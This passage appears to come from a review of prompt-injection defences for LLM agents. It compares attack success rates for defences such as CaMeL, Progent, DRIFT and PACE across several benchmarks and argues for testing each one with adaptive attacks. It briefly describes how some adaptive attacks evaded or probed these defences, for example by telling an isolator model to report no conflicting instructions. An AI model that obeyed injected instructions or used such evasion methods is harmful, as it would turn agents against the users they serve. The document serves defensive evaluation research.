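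CaMeL lowered the attack success rate to 0.2% in both studies, but this was a drop of 46.8 points in one and 62.3 in the other because the undefended rates differed. Relative reductions also differed, since the attack success rate with Progent was 24% of the undefended rate in one study and 11% in the other. The small effects of prompt defences were the least consistent. Repeating the request lowered the rate by 2.4 points in one study and 14.4 in the other, while spotlighting lowered it in one and raised it in the other. The detector, Progent and CaMeL had larger effects, which appeared in both studies.

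Researchers sometimes compare results across papers. On the AgentDyn benchmark, Hempel and colleagues ran only their own system, KAIROS, and took the undefended result from the benchmark's original paper. They report a fall from 37.8% without a defense to 1.7% with KAIROS. This 36-point fall is too large to dismiss as a difference in setup, but the 15.5-point gap above shows how uncertain its exact size is.

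A check's measured effect on utility can also depend on what happens to the calls it blocks. KAIROS allows calls whose important values come from trusted sources. It holds most others until a second model decides, while the agent carries on with the task. When Hempel and colleagues made it refuse those calls outright, benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, with no measurable change in attack success. Two studies of the same check could therefore report very different losses only because doubtful calls were refused in one and reviewed in the other.

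### Low attack success on open-ended tasks

The studies agree that CaMeL completes few or no tasks on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues found that it completed none. In *PACE*, it completed none with two models and 3.75% with the third, and Du and colleagues measured a benign utility of zero. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn comparison because it cannot replan as the tasks require.

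An agent this inactive will also do almost nothing for an attacker. The last column covers Du and colleagues' runs with GPT-4.1 and is based on the assumption that attack success falls in proportion to completed tasks.

| Arm | Utility under attack | Attack success | Attack success expected from inactivity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.1% | 53.7% | – |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
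| CaMeL | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Progent | 4.1% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| Twin Agent | 4.1% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.1% | 5.4% | 29.3% |
| RATION | 57.3% | 1.4% | 55.8% |

Inactivity could explain nearly all of the reduction for the tool filter, CaMeL, Progent and Twin Agent, about half of the reduction for DRIFT, and none of it for RATION. The assumption is crude, because an attacker's goal may need fewer steps than the user's task. CaMeL may well block attacks on these tasks too, but this benchmark can't show whether it does.

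The type of task also changes how much a component appears to contribute within one study. RATION is a call check that limits arguments, tools and running totals, such as the number of emails sent. Du and colleagues added its parts in the same order in two tests. Adding the user's stated limits on totals lowered attack success from 22.4% to 9.1% on AgentDyn, but only from 17.2% to 14.7% in DTap's telecom domain. However, the model and the attacks differed between the tests, as well as the tasks.

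### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Narisetty and colleagues argued in June 2026 that researchers had validated defences outside the model only on fixed sets of attacks. They point out that the same kind of test had once made defences inside the model look strong. Nasr and colleagues then designed attacks against twelve of those defences, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Debenedetti and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that a defence can easily stop any one known attack without being robust. They built AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks.

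Narisetty and colleagues overstate the point in their summary, but later note that some adaptive testing has begun. In their own small test with Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote by hand against Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it covers one weak model and one attack template.

Li and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on DRIFT. In the first, the attacker tells the isolator that the text contains no conflicting instructions and that it should list none. This raised attack success from 1.35% to 2.05%, or four more successes, all in Banking. In the second, PAIR, a model repeatedly rewrites the injection, and attack success reached 1.97%. Both attacks target only the isolator, which Li and colleagues consider the only part an attacker can reach. But neither exploits the validator's approval of every read.

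The adaptive test in *PACE* covers 30 pairs of user task and attacker goal. An attacker model made up to 50 attempts per pair, proposing new injections after seeing how earlier ones had failed. It succeeded on 21 of the 30 pairs against the undefended agent and on none against PACE. The zero alone is weak evidence, because the 95% interval for the true attack success rate against PACE extends to 11.4%. The run records are better evidence because they show that the attacker got the agent to propose the forbidden call in 14 of the pairs, 157 times in all, and that PACE blocked it every time.

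The developers left out Banking and drew all 30 test pairs from those in which the attacker's goal lies outside the user's permission. The test therefore excludes the 40% of AgentDojo's pairs in which the user's permission covers the attacker's calls, and the permission check gives the least protection in those pairs.

Neither study ran adaptive attacks on the versions of its system that had only some of the components, so the measured contributions of DRIFT's planner and PACE's path confinement are based on fixed attack texts.

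### Why each arm needs its own attack

Let y(S, a) be the share of attacks that fail against arm S when the attacker uses text a. A fixed benchmark measures y(S, a₀) for one text a₀. Against an attacker who can try many texts within some budget, the relevant score is

y*(S) = the minimum of y(S, a) over all texts a within that budget.

A component's contribution is then the difference between two such minimums, and the worst text for one arm is usually not the worst for the other. If both arms face only a₀, a filter that recognises the wording of a₀ scores the same as a check that stops the action however the attacker words the request.

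Ma and colleagues tuned attacks with a generator that writes each new injection using only whether earlier attempts succeeded. PIGuard, a classifier trained to spot injections, stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of tuned attacks succeeded. Only 7.7% of tuned attacks succeeded against Progent, which restricts tool calls. Tuned attacks succeeded most often when the user had asked the agent to do whatever a document said. The attacks that still got past KAIROS also exploited such requests.

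Replaying one arm's attacks on the others does not solve the problem. Du and colleagues tuned attacks against RATION and ran the same texts on the other defences. One handwritten attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against the undefended agent, compared with 42.3% for the benchmark's ordinary attacks. Against CaMeL, the rates were 7.8% and 36.4%. These low rates do not show that either agent resists adaptive attacks, because the attack was not adapted to either one.

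Attacks need to be tuned against the bare agent as well, because tuning them only against the defended agent would understate what the defence contributes. Du and colleagues' PAIR attack raised the bare agent's rate to 64.5%, even though they had tuned it against RATION.

### Stronger models leave less to attribute

A component can't remove more attacks than succeed without it. Li and colleagues report that DRIFT reduced attack success to 1.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% with GPT-4o. The reduction was 29 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 50 for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's undefended rate was much higher.

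With newer models there may be almost nothing left to remove. Du and colleagues compared two undefended models on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.2% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 0.0% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 43.2% |
| DTap, travel domain | 50.8% | 53.3% |

On AgentDojo, an attack success rate of 0.2% means at most five successful attacks, so even a component that blocked all of them would not show a significant benefit. Du and colleagues used GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, AgentDyn and ASB partly to avoid this floor effect. Their results on these benchmarks therefore describe a model that is much easier to attack with AgentDojo's text than the one an operator would now choose.

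But GPT-5.4 is not robust in general. It almost completely resisted the attack text used on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, while attacks on ASB and in DTap's travel domain worked about as well as they did on the older model. Across DTap, 38.7% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 without a defence, so a component could still prevent many of these attacks.

Several defences reduced attack success on DTap only slightly. DRIFT lowered the rate to 29.2% and Progent to 31.1%. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, these two defences had cut attack success by factors of about seven and nine. The newer attacks may bypass these defences, or the defences may add less to a stronger model. Running GPT-4.1 on all of DTap with the same arms would help distinguish between these explanations.
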